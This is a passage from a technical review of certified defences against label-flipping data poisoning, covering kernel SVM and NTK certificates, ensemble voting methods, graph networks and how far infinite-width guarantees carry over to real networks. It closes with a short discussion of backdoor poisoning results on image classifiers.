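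Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) had already proved a similar result in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*. They showed that a strongly regularised SVM is equivalent to a classifier that compares a test input's total similarity to each of the two classes. In the notation used here, they require C ≤ 1/(mR²), where R² is the largest kernel value of any input with itself. No other kernel value can exceed R², so this condition is at least as strict as Mohgaonkar and colleagues' condition. The newer work adds the looser condition and uses the result for certification.

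This theorem requires an SVM without a bias. With a bias, the weights in the two classes must have the same total, so they can all equal C only if the classes are the same size, and flipping one label would make the sizes unequal. Carmichael and Marron (2017), in *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions*, showed that an SVM with a bias and classes of unequal size assigns every training point to the larger class once C is small enough.

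The condition also makes the training of the equivalent network very simple. If the network's output starts at zero, no example ever gets beyond the margin, so the hinge loss pulls on all of them with full strength throughout. The equation for the outputs then has the solution

f(t) = (1 − e^(−s)) · C Σᵢ yᵢ Qₜᵢ

at training time s. The sign of this output never changes. Long training only scales up the prediction that the network would make after its first small step, so the certificate holds wherever training stops.

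### Flipping the largest contributions first

Let aᵢ = ŷ yᵢ Qₜᵢ be the contribution of training example i to the clean prediction ŷ. The contributions add up to a positive number S. Flipping one label turns aᵢ into −aᵢ, so flipping a set F of labels changes the total to

S − 2 Σ_{i∈F} aᵢ

The prediction changes once the flipped contributions add up to more than S/2. ScaLabelCert sorts the contributions from largest to smallest and adds them up until the total exceeds S/2. If this takes k contributions, the attacker needs k flips and the certified radius is k − 1.

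No cleverer attack exists. Any k − 1 contributions add up to at most as much as the k − 1 largest, and those did not exceed S/2. The calculation therefore gives the exact radius directly, whereas LabelCert answers yes or no for one budget at a time. (LabelCert counts an output of exactly zero as a success for the attacker and ScaLabelCert does not, so the two can differ by one flip when there is an exact tie.)

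Sorting takes on the order of m log m steps, and the additions take at most m more. For 50,000 labels, that is fewer than a million steps. LabelCert's program would need 2.5 billion variables just for the products Rᵢⱼ.

A small example uses the kernel of the one-hidden-layer ReLU network and five training points on the unit circle. The points at 30, −30 and 60 degrees have the label +1, and those at 120 and 150 degrees have the label −1. The test point is at 0 degrees, and its kernel values with the training points are 1.60, 1.60, 0.94, −0.06 and −0.13. Multiplying these values by the labels makes all five contributions positive. They add up to 4.33, so the network predicts the positive class.

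To reverse the prediction, the attacker has to flip contributions that add up to more than 2.17. The largest is 1.60, but the two largest, at 30 and −30 degrees, add up to 3.21. Flipping both labels lowers the total from 4.33 to −2.08. The attacker therefore needs two flips, and the certified radius is 1.

The point at 60 degrees has the largest row sum:

1.60 + 0.32 + 2.00 + 0.94 + 0.32 ≈ 5.18

C must therefore be at most 1/5.18, or about 0.19. The older condition would require C ≤ 0.10.

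The radius does not hold for larger values of C. With C = 10, flipping only the label at 30 degrees changes the prediction. The SVM then gives large weights to the points at 30 and 60 degrees, which are close together and now have opposite labels, and the output for the test point falls to about −0.27.

Flipping slightly more than half of all labels is enough to change any prediction, because the largest contributions are at least as large as the average one. The radius approaches this limit when the contributions are nearly equal. If a few very similar training examples account for most of the total, a few flips are enough.

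### More than two classes

With K classes, ScaLabelCert trains one SVM per class against the others, as LabelCert does. The SVMs share a kernel, so one condition on C covers them all. Let p_c be the sum of the kernel values between the test input and the training examples labelled c. The SVM for class c outputs C times the difference between p_c and the sum for all other classes. This equals 2C·p_c minus a term that is the same for every class, so the predicted class is the one with the largest p_c.

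Suppose the attacker wants a rival class to overtake the predicted class. The gap between their sums shrinks by a known amount with each change of label:

| Current label of the training example | Kernel value with the test input | Best new label | Reduction in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted class | positive | rival class | 2Qₜᵢ |
| Rival class | negative | predicted class | 2·abs(Qₜᵢ) |
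| Any other class | positive | rival class | Qₜᵢ |
| Any other class | negative | predicted class | abs(Qₜᵢ) |

In the remaining cases, a change would not help. The method sorts the possible reductions and adds them up, starting with the largest, until they exceed the gap. It repeats this for each rival and takes the smallest number of flips. The total running time is of order K·m log m.

This calculation does not check whether the rival also beats all the other classes, but the result is still exact. If a third class scores highest after the flips, the prediction has still changed, and the same flips count as an attack in favour of that class. The smallest number of flips over all rivals is therefore the same with or without the check. Forcing the model to predict one particular class is a harder problem, which matters for ensembles but not for a single model.

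### Kernel regression works at any strength

For a network trained with the squared loss, the same sorting works for any λ if the regression weights wᵢ replace Qₜᵢ, because those weights do not depend on the labels. The table compares the contributions in the circle example, with sums computed from unrounded values.

| Training point | Label | SVM with small C | Regression, λ = 1 | Regression, λ = 0 |
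|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | +1 | 1.60 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| −30° | +1 | 1.60 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 60° | +1 | 0.94 | 0.10 | −0.12 |
| 120° | −1 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 150° | −1 | 0.13 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| Sum | | 4.33 | 0.94 | 1.09 |
| Flips needed | | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Without regularisation, the point at 30 degrees contributes more than half of the total, so one flip reverses the prediction. With λ = 1, the points have more even influence and the attacker needs two flips. As λ grows further, the weights become proportional to the kernel values Qₜᵢ, and regression gives the same classifier as the SVM with small C.

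Regression's disadvantage is that its weights depend on the whole training kernel. For CIFAR-10, this matrix has 2.5 billion entries, and finding the weights means solving a system of 50,000 equations. The SVM with small C needs only the kernel values between the test input and the training examples. It doesn't require computing the largest row sum, because every C below the threshold gives the same classifier.

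This also addresses a limitation of LabelCert, whose guarantee does not cover attacks that lead the defender to choose a different C. If the defender has decided in advance to use a sufficiently small C, they do not need to tune it, so an attack cannot change their choice.

### Results on images

Mohgaonkar and colleagues tested single models on MNIST (handwritten digits), on CIFAR-10, and on telling ones from sevens in MNIST. The models classify features that existing networks, trained without labels, extract from each image. For MNIST, the network is RotNet, which learned by predicting how images had been rotated. For CIFAR-10, it is SimCLR, which learned to give similar features to differently altered copies of the same image.

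An infinitely wide network then classifies the features. For MNIST it has one convolutional layer, and for CIFAR-10 it has one fully connected hidden layer with no activation function. The researchers used the SVM with small C for all three tasks, but ran regression on a full training set only for ones and sevens because it is computationally demanding.

On CIFAR-10, the SVM had "non-trivial" certified accuracy for up to 1,000 flipped labels, or 2% of the training set. An earlier voting method could not certify any test image beyond 500 flips, and a method that bounds the training of a finite linear classifier on the same features also certified less than the SVM. On ones and sevens, the regression model had a certified accuracy of almost 80% at a budget where the best ensemble of such models had dropped to zero.

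The 1,000 flips compare with a highest possible radius of less than 2,500 on CIFAR-10 if all kernel values are positive. In that case, an attacker can always succeed by relabelling half of the predicted class's 5,000 training images as the runner-up class, starting with those most similar to the test image.

In these figures, the attacker can choose different flips for every test image. ScaLabelCert has no counterpart to LabelCert's collective certificate. Fixed weights would simplify collective certification too, but sorting would not solve it, because the training examples that matter most may differ between test images.

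### What small C does to accuracy

With small C, the SVM no longer ignores examples that are easy to classify. It gives easy and difficult examples the same weight, so how much each one affects a prediction depends only on its similarity to the test input.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues measured how C affects accuracy on CIFAR-10 by cross-validating over a range of C values, and by training on random subsets of different sizes and testing on the full test set. As expected, accuracy did not change with C below the threshold. They conclude that accuracy remains competitive there, but acknowledge that such a small C may not give the best accuracy on clean data.

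They did not run this comparison on MNIST, because the threshold there is around 100, far higher than on CIFAR-10. That reason is not convincing, because a high threshold only means that the kernel values are small. It does not show whether a C above the threshold would be more accurate.

Evidence from other data is mixed. In *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, van Rooyen and colleagues compared the equal-weight classifier with one trained on the ordinary hinge loss. With clean labels, the two had the same error rate on three of four small data sets, but on the fourth the error rate was 19% for the equal-weight classifier and 5% for the hinge-loss classifier. When labels were randomly flipped, the equal-weight classifier often did better. On the iris data with 40% of labels flipped, its error rate was 13%, compared with 35% for the hinge-loss classifier.

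The SimCLR features probably explain part of the good result on CIFAR-10. If they already place images of the same class close together, even a simple comparison of similarities will classify most images correctly. The loss of accuracy could be much larger on raw pixels.

### A simple classifier on fixed features

Mohgaonkar and colleagues note that the SVM with small C can be seen as a weighted nearest-neighbour model, in which each training example votes for its own label with weight Qₜᵢ. The greedy certificate is a weighted version of the vote count used for nearest-neighbour classifiers. The main difference is that all training examples vote, not just the closest few. *An Average Classification Algorithm* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) describes this kind of classifier as simple to explain but demanding in memory and computation, because each prediction uses the whole training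 set.

The CIFAR-10 classifier is even simpler. The general formula in Bietti and Bach (2020), *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*, implies that a network with one hidden layer, no biases and no activation function has the kernel 2x·x′. The sum for each class is therefore twice the inner product of the test image's features with the sum of that class's feature vectors. Since the classes are the same size, the model picks the class whose average feature vector has the largest inner product with the test image's features. Prediction needs only ten stored vectors, but the certificate still needs all 50,000 training examples.

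The certificate is exact for an infinitely wide neural network on CIFAR-10, but that network is a linear classifier based on class averages. Most of the image recognition happens in SimCLR, an ordinary finite network whose training the certificate does not analyse. The guarantee against label flipping still covers the whole system, from pixels to prediction, because SimCLR never uses the labels. It would no longer apply if an attacker could alter the training images, because that might change the features SimCLR produces.

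Mohgaonkar and colleagues argue that a small C suits robust models anyway, since it encourages larger margins and limits the influence of any single, possibly corrupted, example. The circle example is consistent with this, as one flip is enough at C = 10 but not below C = 0.19. Their regression experiments with ensembles are too, as a few flips could easily change weakly regularised members. Van Rooyen and colleagues report results that also fit the argument, but for random flips, which partly cancel out, whereas an attacker picks the labels that matter most.

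None of this shows how much a small C raises or lowers certified accuracy on real data. A less regularised SVM might classify more test images correctly and with a larger lead over the runner-up class, which could make up for the greater influence of individual labels. ScaLabelCert cannot be used to test this because it does not apply above the threshold, but on small data sets one could use LabelCert to certify the same network at many values of C.

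## Ensembles that use what is known about each member

Besides choosing a small C, one can limit the influence of any one training example by training many classifiers, using each example to train only one of them, and taking a vote. The usual certificates for such votes ignore how the individual classifiers work. Mohgaonkar and colleagues developed EnsembleCert to use this information.

### Partition aggregation

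*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into k disjoint parts, trains one classifier, a member of the ensemble, on each part, and predicts the class with the most votes. Each example is assigned to a part based only on its own content, such as the sum of an image's pixel values, so adding or removing an example changes only one part. Training must be deterministic, with fixed random seeds, so that an unchanged part always produces the same member.

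The certificate assumes that a single altered example is enough to make a member vote for any class the attacker likes. As in the nearest-neighbour vote, each altered example then narrows the gap by at most two. If the winning class has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the prediction survives any r changes with

r ≤ ⌊(n₁ − n₂)/2⌋

where one has to subtract 1 from the gap first if a tie would go to the runner-up.

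The rule works for any classifier and any kind of change, but replacing an example counts as two changes because the old and new versions may belong to different parts. For label flips, Levine and Feizi assign images to parts without looking at the labels, so each flip counts as one change. All members can also share features learned from the whole set of unlabelled images. The table shows their results for CIFAR-10. The median is the number of flips at which half of all test images are still both correctly classified and certified.

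| Members | Labels per member | Average accuracy of a member | Accuracy of the vote | Median certified flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
| 250 | 200 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |

With 50 members, the median equals the largest radius the formula allows, k/2. Only adding members can raise it, but each member then learns from fewer labels and makes more mistakes. If an attacker can add or remove whole images, the members can't share features in this way, and the best median was nine.

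*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) later let members train on overlapping parts of the data, and *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) added a second vote between the top two classes. Both still assume that one altered example can change how a member votes.

### The cheapest way to overturn a vote

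EnsembleCert replaces this assumption with the number of flips that each member provably withstands, which ScaLabelCert can compute. Suppose five members vote 4 to 1 between two classes. The old rule certifies ⌊3/2⌋ = 1 flip. Now suppose that changing the votes of the four majority members takes 3, 4, 6 and 9 flips respectively. The attacker must change two of these votes to change the prediction, which takes at least 3 + 4 = 7 flips, so the prediction withstands 6.

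With more than two classes, the attacker has more options. Switching a member's vote from the winner to the rival narrows the gap between them by two. Switching a vote from the winner to a third class, or from a third class to the rival, narrows it by one. Suppose the votes are 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, and ties go to A. For B to overtake A, the gap has to shrink by three. If turning A's voters to B again takes 3, 4, 6 and 9 flips and turning C's voter to B takes 2, the smallest attack turns one of A's voters and C's voter, using 5 flips. Turning two of A's voters would take 7.

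Mohgaonkar and colleagues show that this is a multiple-choice knapsack problem, in which one picks exactly one item from each of several groups to get the best total value within a weight limit. Here each member is a group, and the items are the ways the attacker can treat it, including leaving it alone. Knapsack problems are hard when the weights can be large, but here each choice narrows the gap by only 0, 1 or 2 votes. Building a table of the smallest attack that achieves each possible reduction solves the problem in on the order of k² steps for each rival class. As with ScaLabelCert, it is enough to find the smallest attack that lets each rival overtake the current winner, then take the smallest of these.

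The result is exact if the flip counts are exact. But with more than two classes, finding the fewest flips that make a member predict one particular class is NP-hard. Mohgaonkar and colleagues therefore use a lower bound for the certificate, and compute an upper bound to see how far off the lower bound could be. The two bounds are nearly equal in their experiments. Certifying one CIFAR-10 image takes about 5 seconds with 50 members and just under two minutes with 500.

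### Fewer members, more certified flips

EnsembleCert can never certify less than the old rule, because changing a member's prediction always takes at least one label flip. The improvement is largest when there are few members, each with many labels. With kernel regression on CIFAR-10 and λ = 100, EnsembleCert certified a ten-member ensemble against a median of 219 flips, while the old rule could have certified at most five. With 1,000 members, the median was 173. On MNIST with λ = 0.1, the median was 356 flips for 12 members and 82 for 1,200. These medians cover only the test images that the ensemble classifies correctly.

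Mohgaonkar and colleagues see this as challenging the idea that strong guarantees need heavy partitioning. Their conclusion holds for the members they tested, but not for partition aggregation in general. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi reached a median of 392 flips with 1,000 linear classifiers on features from the same pretrained network, and their median is stricter because it counts misclassified images as failures. On MNIST, they reached a median of 485 with 1,200 members. In both cases, a large ensemble with the old rule did better than the small ensemble with EnsembleCert.

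Changing the number of members while keeping λ fixed also changes how strongly each member is regularised, which complicates the comparison. The training objective sums the errors over all examples but adds the penalty only once, so λ = 100 has a much stronger effect on a member with 50 images than on one with 5,000. Choosing the best λ for each ensemble size would be fairer.

The trend reverses when λ is small. On CIFAR-10, the reversal came somewhere between λ = 1 and λ = 5, and at λ = 0.01 the median grew almost in proportion to the number of members. Mohgaonkar and colleagues suggest that a few label flips can change a weakly regularised member's prediction even if it was trained on many labels. In that case, the old assumption is nearly true, and adding members is the main way to gain robustness.

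For SVMs with small C, changing the number of members made little difference on CIFAR-10 or on telling ones from sevens, until there were so many members that the old rule did just as well. On MNIST, the median fell sharply at first and then levelled off.

### Does partitioning help?

Mohgaonkar and colleagues also compared ensembles with a single model of the same kind trained on all the data. The single model had clearly higher certified accuracy, both for the kernel methods and for linear classifiers with randomised smoothing.

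Splitting the training data among ensemble members can reduce the number of label flips an attacker needs. Suppose an SVM with small C is trained on 75 examples that all contribute equally to the current prediction. Reversing the prediction of this single model takes 38 flips. If the data are instead split into five parts of 15, with one member trained on each, reversing a member's prediction takes 8 flips and the attacker needs three members, so 24 flips are enough. The attacker can ignore the other two members, just as a party can win an election by narrowly winning most districts.

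| Members | Flips to turn one member | Members to turn | Flips certified by EnsembleCert | Flips certified by the old rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 1 | 37 | 0 |
| 3 | 13 | 2 | 25 | 1 |
| 5 | 8 | 3 | 23 | 2 |
| 15 | 3 | 8 | 23 | 7 |
| 25 | 2 | 13 | 25 | 12 |
| 75 | 1 | 38 | 37 | 37 |

In this example, partitioning lowers robustness or leaves it unchanged, but the old rule certifies more flips as members are added because its proof becomes tighter. The table also resembles the SVM results, in which the single model did best and the number of members otherwise mattered little. Real data are less tidy because contributions differ and members with few labels make more mistakes.

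Partitioning can help when a few examples dominate the prediction. In the circle example from the previous section, one flipped label reversed the prediction of unregularised regression. In a partitioned ensemble, that label could have changed only one vote. Partitioning helps less when the members are strongly regularised.

When each member is trained on only one label, an ensemble can be equivalent to a single model. To tell ones from sevens, Levine and Feizi sorted the images into two clusters without using labels. Each member predicted the label of its training image if the test image was in the same cluster, and the opposite label otherwise. The vote had a certified accuracy of 95.5% with 5,952 of the 13,007 labels flipped. This vote is equivalent to a single SVM with small C, whose kernel is +1 for two images in the same cluster and −1 otherwise. It is robust because the clusters match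 the digits so well that nearly all the labels support the same answer.

Partitioning also has theoretical support. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that if accurate prediction requires at least n clean examples, no defence can tolerate more than about m/n poisoned examples in a training set of m. Partition aggregation would then be optimal, up to a constant factor, if its members learn from as few examples as possible. They proved the conjecture for some idealised problems, including classes with normally distributed features. A single model can still do better by a constant factor, as in the example with 75 labels, where it withstands about one and a half times as many flips as an ensemble of five.

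The same work discusses nearest-neighbour defences that had certified more than partition aggregation in an earlier evaluation. Partition aggregation became about as robust when the researchers built its ensemble members on the same nearest-neighbour principle. The choice of learning method can therefore matter more than partitioning the data.

Training a large ensemble may take less time than its size suggests, because each member trains on only a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi's 1,000 linear classifiers for CIFAR-10 took about 20 seconds each, or five and a half hours in total on one graphics processor, not counting the shared features. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, also used narrower networks as the number of members grew. On 1.28 million small ImageNet photographs, 16 members took 2.9 hours to train,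 compared with 5.3 hours for one full-sized network. Predictions for 50,000 images took the ensemble 78 seconds, compared with 14 for the single network.

The old rule also applies more widely, because it needs no certificates for the individual members, whereas EnsembleCert does, and good certificates for finite networks are scarce. Mohgaonkar and colleagues tried EnsembleCert with finite linear classifiers, using a looser certificate that bounds their training. EnsembleCert still certified much more than the old rule, but the computation was so demanding that they tested only a few members.

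### Altered labels and links in graphs

QPCert and LabelCert assume that the attacker does not change a graph's links. ST-GPA (Gosch et al., 2026), the voting method compared with LabelCert earlier, also covers attackers who add or delete links. It works with ordinary finite GNNs.

To protect against flipped labels, each member uses the whole graph but only its own part of the labels. To protect against altered links, it uses all the labels but only its own part of the links. The method assigns each label or link to a part based on the features of the nodes involved, so flipping a label, or adding or deleting a link, affects one member. Moving a link counts as two changes. If the attacker can alter both labels and links, the method divides both, and the vote margin limits the total number of changes the guarantee covers.

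Plain partition aggregation works badly on graphs because they have so few labels and links to divide. The version of Cora-ML used in these tests has 2,810 nodes in seven classes, 843 training labels and 7,981 links. With 80 members, each gets about ten labels, and the vote's accuracy drops to about 40%, compared with 79% for a single GCN trained on all the labels. With more than 50 members, dividing the links leaves each member with an almost unconnected graph.

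ST-GPA therefore lets each member generate additional training data. To add labels, a member first spreads the known labels along links to nearby nodes and adds the 50 most confident guesses per class. It then trains a GNN on the enlarged set and adds the GNN's most confident predictions in the same way. To add links, a member trains a GNN on the sparse graph and connects nodes that the GNN confidently assigns to the same class, often adding many more links than the original graph had. It then trains a second GNN on the result. Members never share the data they generate, so a poisoned label or link still affects only one vote.

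This brought the accuracy of the vote back to roughly 70% to 80% on most of the graphs, which is a large improvement for flipped labels. The result is less impressive for altered links, because a plain network that ignores links is immune to this attack and reaches 74% on Cora-ML. A link certificate is useful only while its certified accuracy is higher than the plain network's accuracy. ST-GPA meets this condition for limited budgets, but an earlier partition-based method, PGNNCert, stayed below the plain network on every graph in the comparison.

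On two-class Cora-ML with 10% of the labels flipped, the vote's certified accuracy was 3.6 points higher than LabelCert's. LabelCert's figure is exact, while the vote's is only a lower bound, which suggests that the vote is more robust than the single network. But partitioning may not be the reason, because the vote's members also generated extra labels for themselves and the single network did not. The result also depends on the network. At a 5% budget, LabelCert's figure for APPNP is almost 13 points above the vote's.

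ST-GPA's clearest advantage is scale. LabelCert can handle a few hundred labels at most, but Gosch and colleagues used ST-GPA to certify predictions against label flips on ogbn-arxiv, a citation network of 169,343 papers in 40 classes, with 9,600 training labels. Training each member took about 41 seconds. The link certificate does not reach graphs of this size because generating and training on so many extra links takes too long. On small graphs, the combined certificate has only enough data for about ten members, which gives almost no protection against even one change. On PubMed, a citation network with 19,717 nodes, 250 members were feasible and the guarantees were more useful.

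The method also depends on linked nodes usually belonging to the same class. On synthetic graphs, it began to help when 60% of links joined nodes of the same class, and it worked well when more than 70% did. In Cora, a related citation network, the share is 81%.

It is unclear how much ST-GPA underestimates robustness. An attack on the links designed for a single GCN barely reduced the accuracy of an 800-member ensemble, but an attack designed for the ensemble's vote might reduce it more. EnsembleCert replaces the assumption that one change is enough to flip a member's vote. Doing the same for ST-GPA would require a certificate for finite GNNs that train partly on their own predictions.

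## What an infinite-width guarantee says about a real network

The NTK certificates apply to kernel machines, namely SVMs and kernel regression. A real network has finite width, and its output differs from the kernel machine's. In the two-point example, QPCert proves that the attacker cannot push the SVM's output below 0.17. That guarantee carries over to a finite-width network if the network's output stays within 0.17 of the SVM's for every data set the attacker's budget allows. If the difference can reach 0.2, the attacker may succeed.

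The certificates only test whether the lowest output is above zero. If the network differs from the SVM, this test can certify a prediction that an attacker can reverse. Sabanayagam and colleagues write that their certificate becomes incomplete for a network that is not wide enough, which understates the problem, because an incomplete certificate never certifies such a prediction. To stay sound, the test would have to compare the lowest output with an upper limit on the gap between the network's output and the SVM's.

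### Why the gap shrinks with width

Each weight in a wide network moves very little during training, but *On the linearity of large non-linear models* shows that this does not explain why the kernel stays fixed. If w weights each move by about 1/√w, the parameter vector moves a distance of about 1, however large w is. It cannot move much less, because training has to change the output by a fixed amount and the length of the gradient does not grow with width.

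The curvature of the output as a function of the parameters shrinks as the width w grows. In a network with one hidden layer, smooth activations and fixed outgoing weights, each incoming weight affects only its own neuron, so the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) is diagonal. Every diagonal entry contains the factor 1/√w, so the curvature in any direction is at most of order 1/√w. The gradient does not shrink in this way, because its length combines the contributions of all w neurons.

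The paper proves the same rate, up to logarithmic factors, for deeper fully connected, convolutional and residual networks. The result holds with high probability within any fixed distance R of the starting weights. The width w is now that of the narrowest hidden layer, so a single narrow layer can make the approximation poor even if the others are very wide.

### Checking the published bounds

The curvature theorem does not directly limit the gap between a trained network and its kernel machine. Chen and colleagues derived such a limit for training with the penalty (λ/2)‖W‖² on the last layer's weights. For a test input, and leaving out constants, it is

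exp(β‖qₜ‖) · R^(3L+1) · ρ · m · ln w / (λ√w)

where L is the number of hidden layers, ρ limits the slope of the loss, β limits how fast that slope changes, and qₜ holds the kernel values between the test input and the training examples. The certificate papers usually quote only the factor ln w/√w, but LabelCert's appendix gives a different formula, R^(3L+1) · ρ · ln w/(Cw), in which ρ describes the activation function.

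| Source | What it limits | Dependence on width | Dependence on regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the linearity of large non-linear models* | curvature | 1/√w, up to logarithms | none |
| Chen and colleagues | gap, for smooth losses | ln w/√w | 1/λ, which equals C |
| Sabanayagam and colleagues, main text | gap | ln w/√w | not stated |
| Sabanayagam and colleagues, appendix | gap | ln w/w | 1/C |

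The appendix presents its bound as the one from the original curvature paper, but it has w in the denominator where that paper has √w. At a width of 10,000, the two differ by a factor of 100. The appendix also seems to have C on the wrong side of the fraction. LabelCert's training loss multiplies the penalty by 1/(2C), so λ = 1/C, and Chen and colleagues' factor 1/λ becomes C. For the six-class Citeseer networks, where C = 0.0001, C and 1/C differ by a factor of 100 million.

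Chen and colleagues' bound does not settle the matter for SVMs either. It requires a finite β, and the hinge loss that LabelCert and QPCert use has none because its slope jumps at the kink. The bound's exponential factor is also doubtful. The proof derives it from Grönwall's inequality, which limits how far apart two solutions of a differential equation can drift, but the correct form of that inequality gives a factor that can grow exponentially with training time.

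A repair looks possible because the hinge loss is convex. With a fixed kernel, regularised training on a convex loss brings any two models together at a rate of at least λ. A small change in the kernel can therefore separate them by at most an amount proportional to the size of the change divided by λ. This argument is only a sketch of a proof, but it would remove the exponential and keep the factors 1/λ and ln w/√w.

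Even a corrected bound would not be enough to determine how wide a network must be. Sabanayagam and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute the bound without knowing its constants, and they call finding them an open question. The constants matter a great deal because ln w/√w falls slowly as the width w grows. If the gap were exactly ln w/√w, a width of about 8,100 would reduce it to 0.1. If the gap were ten times as large, the width would have to be about 2.1 million. The factor R^(3L+1) can be much larger than ten. For R = 3, it is 81 with one hidden layer and about 1.6 million with four.

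### A penalty that changes the kernel

The bounds also assume that R stays fixed as the network gets wider. This fails in the one-hidden-layer ReLU network when a penalty pulls the last layer's weights towards zero. The penalty produces the term −f(x) in the equation for the outputs, but it also shrinks the starting value of every outgoing weight by the factor e^(−s) at training time s. The w outgoing weights each start at a size of about 1, so together they travel a distance of order √w.

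This changes the kernel even at infinite width. The part that comes from the incoming weights is proportional to the average squared outgoing weight, so it falls as e^(−2s). For inputs of length 1 and a small C, solving the equation for the outputs gives

f(t) = C(1 − e^(−s)) Σᵢ yᵢ (κ₁(zₜᵢ) + e^(−s) zₜᵢ κ₀(zₜᵢ))

where zₜᵢ is the cosine of the angle between the test input and training example i. Early in training, the network predicts what the SVM with the full NTK would predict. After long training only κ₁ is left, the kernel of a network in which only the output layer learns.

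LabelCert and ScaLabelCert can handle this because they accept any kernel, so one could run them with κ₁. In the circle example, this gives the same certified radius of 1. Switching to κ₁ changes nothing for one-hidden-layer networks with no activation function and small C, such as ScaLabelCert's CIFAR-10 classifier, because both parts of the kernel are proportional to the same inner product.

The alternative penalty, on the distance of all parameters from their starting values, preserves the full NTK and also gives an explicit limit on R. If all outputs start at zero, each of the m examples has a hinge loss of 1, so the SVM's training objective starts at C·m. Training never raises the objective, so ½R² is at most C·m, and R is at most √(2Cm).

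### Does a small C demand wider networks?

The misplaced C in LabelCert's appendix implies that the gap grows in proportion to 1/C. If that were true, the small C that makes ScaLabelCert fast would also widen the gap. The largest C it allows falls roughly as 1/m, so larger training sets would need wider networks. This inference appears to be wrong because it depends on the misplaced C, and none of the certificate papers draws it.

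A simple case shows what happens instead. Suppose a network starts with zero output, trains on the hinge loss without a penalty, and stops before any example passes the margin. Every training example then pulls with full strength throughout, and the output at time s is

f(t) = C · s · Σᵢ yᵢ Q̄ₜᵢ

where Q̄ₜᵢ is the average over training of the network's own changing kernel. This formula holds at any width. It is a special case of a result by Chen and colleagues, who note that the hinge loss gives a genuine kernel machine at this early stage of training. C multiplies the prediction and the error alike, so for a given amount of training it has no effect on whether the network and the SVM agree.

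Whether a finite network agrees with the infinite-width prediction depends on how large the kernel errors are relative to the total left after an attack. In the circle example, flipping the label at 30 degrees reduces the total from 4.33 to 1.12. With five training points, the prediction stays the same if each averaged kernel value is within 0.22 of its infinite-width value. Without an attack, errors of up to 0.87 would not change it. The allowable error shrinks with each flip, so a finite network's prediction may change before the number of flips reaches the certified limit.

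A small C may even help, because it keeps the parameters close to where they started. If the penalty is on distance from the start, the parameters can move at most √(2Cm), where m is the number of labels. For the GCN, this limit is about 5.5 on two-class Citeseer (C = 0.75, m = 20) and 0.15 on six-class Citeseer (C = 0.0001, m = 120). The limit stays the same for larger training sets if C falls in proportion to 1/m.

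### One set of starting weights

The certificates use a kernel averaged over all possible random starting weights, but a real network starts from one set. Chen and colleagues compare each network with an SVM that uses the kernel at that network's own starting weights. Their bound therefore does not account for the difference between this kernel and the averaged one.

We can calculate the typical size of this difference for the one-hidden-layer ReLU network. With w hidden neurons, the kernel value of an input of length 1 with itself is 2 on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5/√w. That is 0.35 for 100 neurons, 0.11 for 1,000 and 0.035 for 10,000. For two perpendicular inputs of length 1, the standard deviation is about 0.95/√w. Random initialization alone would therefore be unlikely to change the result of the circle example at a width of 1,000, but the kernel also changes during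 training.

Someone who has already chosen the starting weights could avoid this error by computing the kernel from those weights and giving it to LabelCert. This would be harder with QPCert because its limits on the kernel values come from the formulas for the averaged kernel.

In these results, "with high probability" refers to the random starting weights, not to the attacker's choices. If the attacker only flips labels, one favourable set of starting weights makes the bound hold for every attack that keeps the parameters within the distance R, because the curvature depends on the inputs and the weights but not on the labels. If the attacker alters features, proving that the bound holds for all the altered inputs at once requires a further argument.

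### Networks that learn features

Ordinary networks are often far from the regime where these bounds are useful. Their hidden layers change substantially during training, so inputs with the same label come to have similar internal representations. This process, called feature learning, changes the kernel. Because the new representations depend on the labels, an attacker who flips labels can also change which examples the network treats as similar. LabelCert and ScaLabelCert do not account for this because they assume a fixed kernel.

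*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) shows this effect in a backdoor attack on a deep network trained on CIFAR-10. The attack placed a small mark on 1% of the training images and labelled them as a target class. In pixel space, marked images from other classes stayed mixed with clean images of their original class, but the network learned a representation in its last hidden layer that moved them towards the target class.

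Feature learning also affects accuracy. Arora and colleagues reported in 2019 that kernel regression with a convolutional NTK was about 6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 than the corresponding finite network without batch normalisation. Mohgaonkar and colleagues consider the kernel's performance competitive. But even equal accuracy would not show that two models are equally robust. In *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels*, Hayase and Oh (2022) attacked two kernel models that were both 93% accurate on clean training data. With the NTK, one poisoned image planted a backdoor that worked on all the training images carrying the trigger. With the Laplace kernel, which depends only on the distance between inputs, ten poisoned images achieved a success rate of only 11%.

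### Do kernel predictions of poisoning carry over?

Hayase and Oh also tested how well a kernel predicts the effect of poisoning on a trained network. The network was convolutional, had about ten million parameters, and learned to tell trucks from deer in CIFAR-10. They used a kernel to choose poisoned images that would plant a backdoor, then trained the network on the poisoned data. The table shows how often the trigger produced the attacker's label on test images. For comparison, the last column gives the result for images poisoned in the usual way, by adding the trigger to randomly chosen images.

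| Poisoned images | Success predicted by the kernel | Success on the trained network | Success of ordinary poisoned images on the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.2% | 11.0% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 35.2% | 7.6% |
| 10 | 95.2% | 72.1% | 21.3% |
| 30 | 96.4% | 90.7% | 49.6% |

The kernel was useful for designing attacks but poor at predicting how many poisoned images they needed. Its prediction was nearly right with 30 images but far too high with one.

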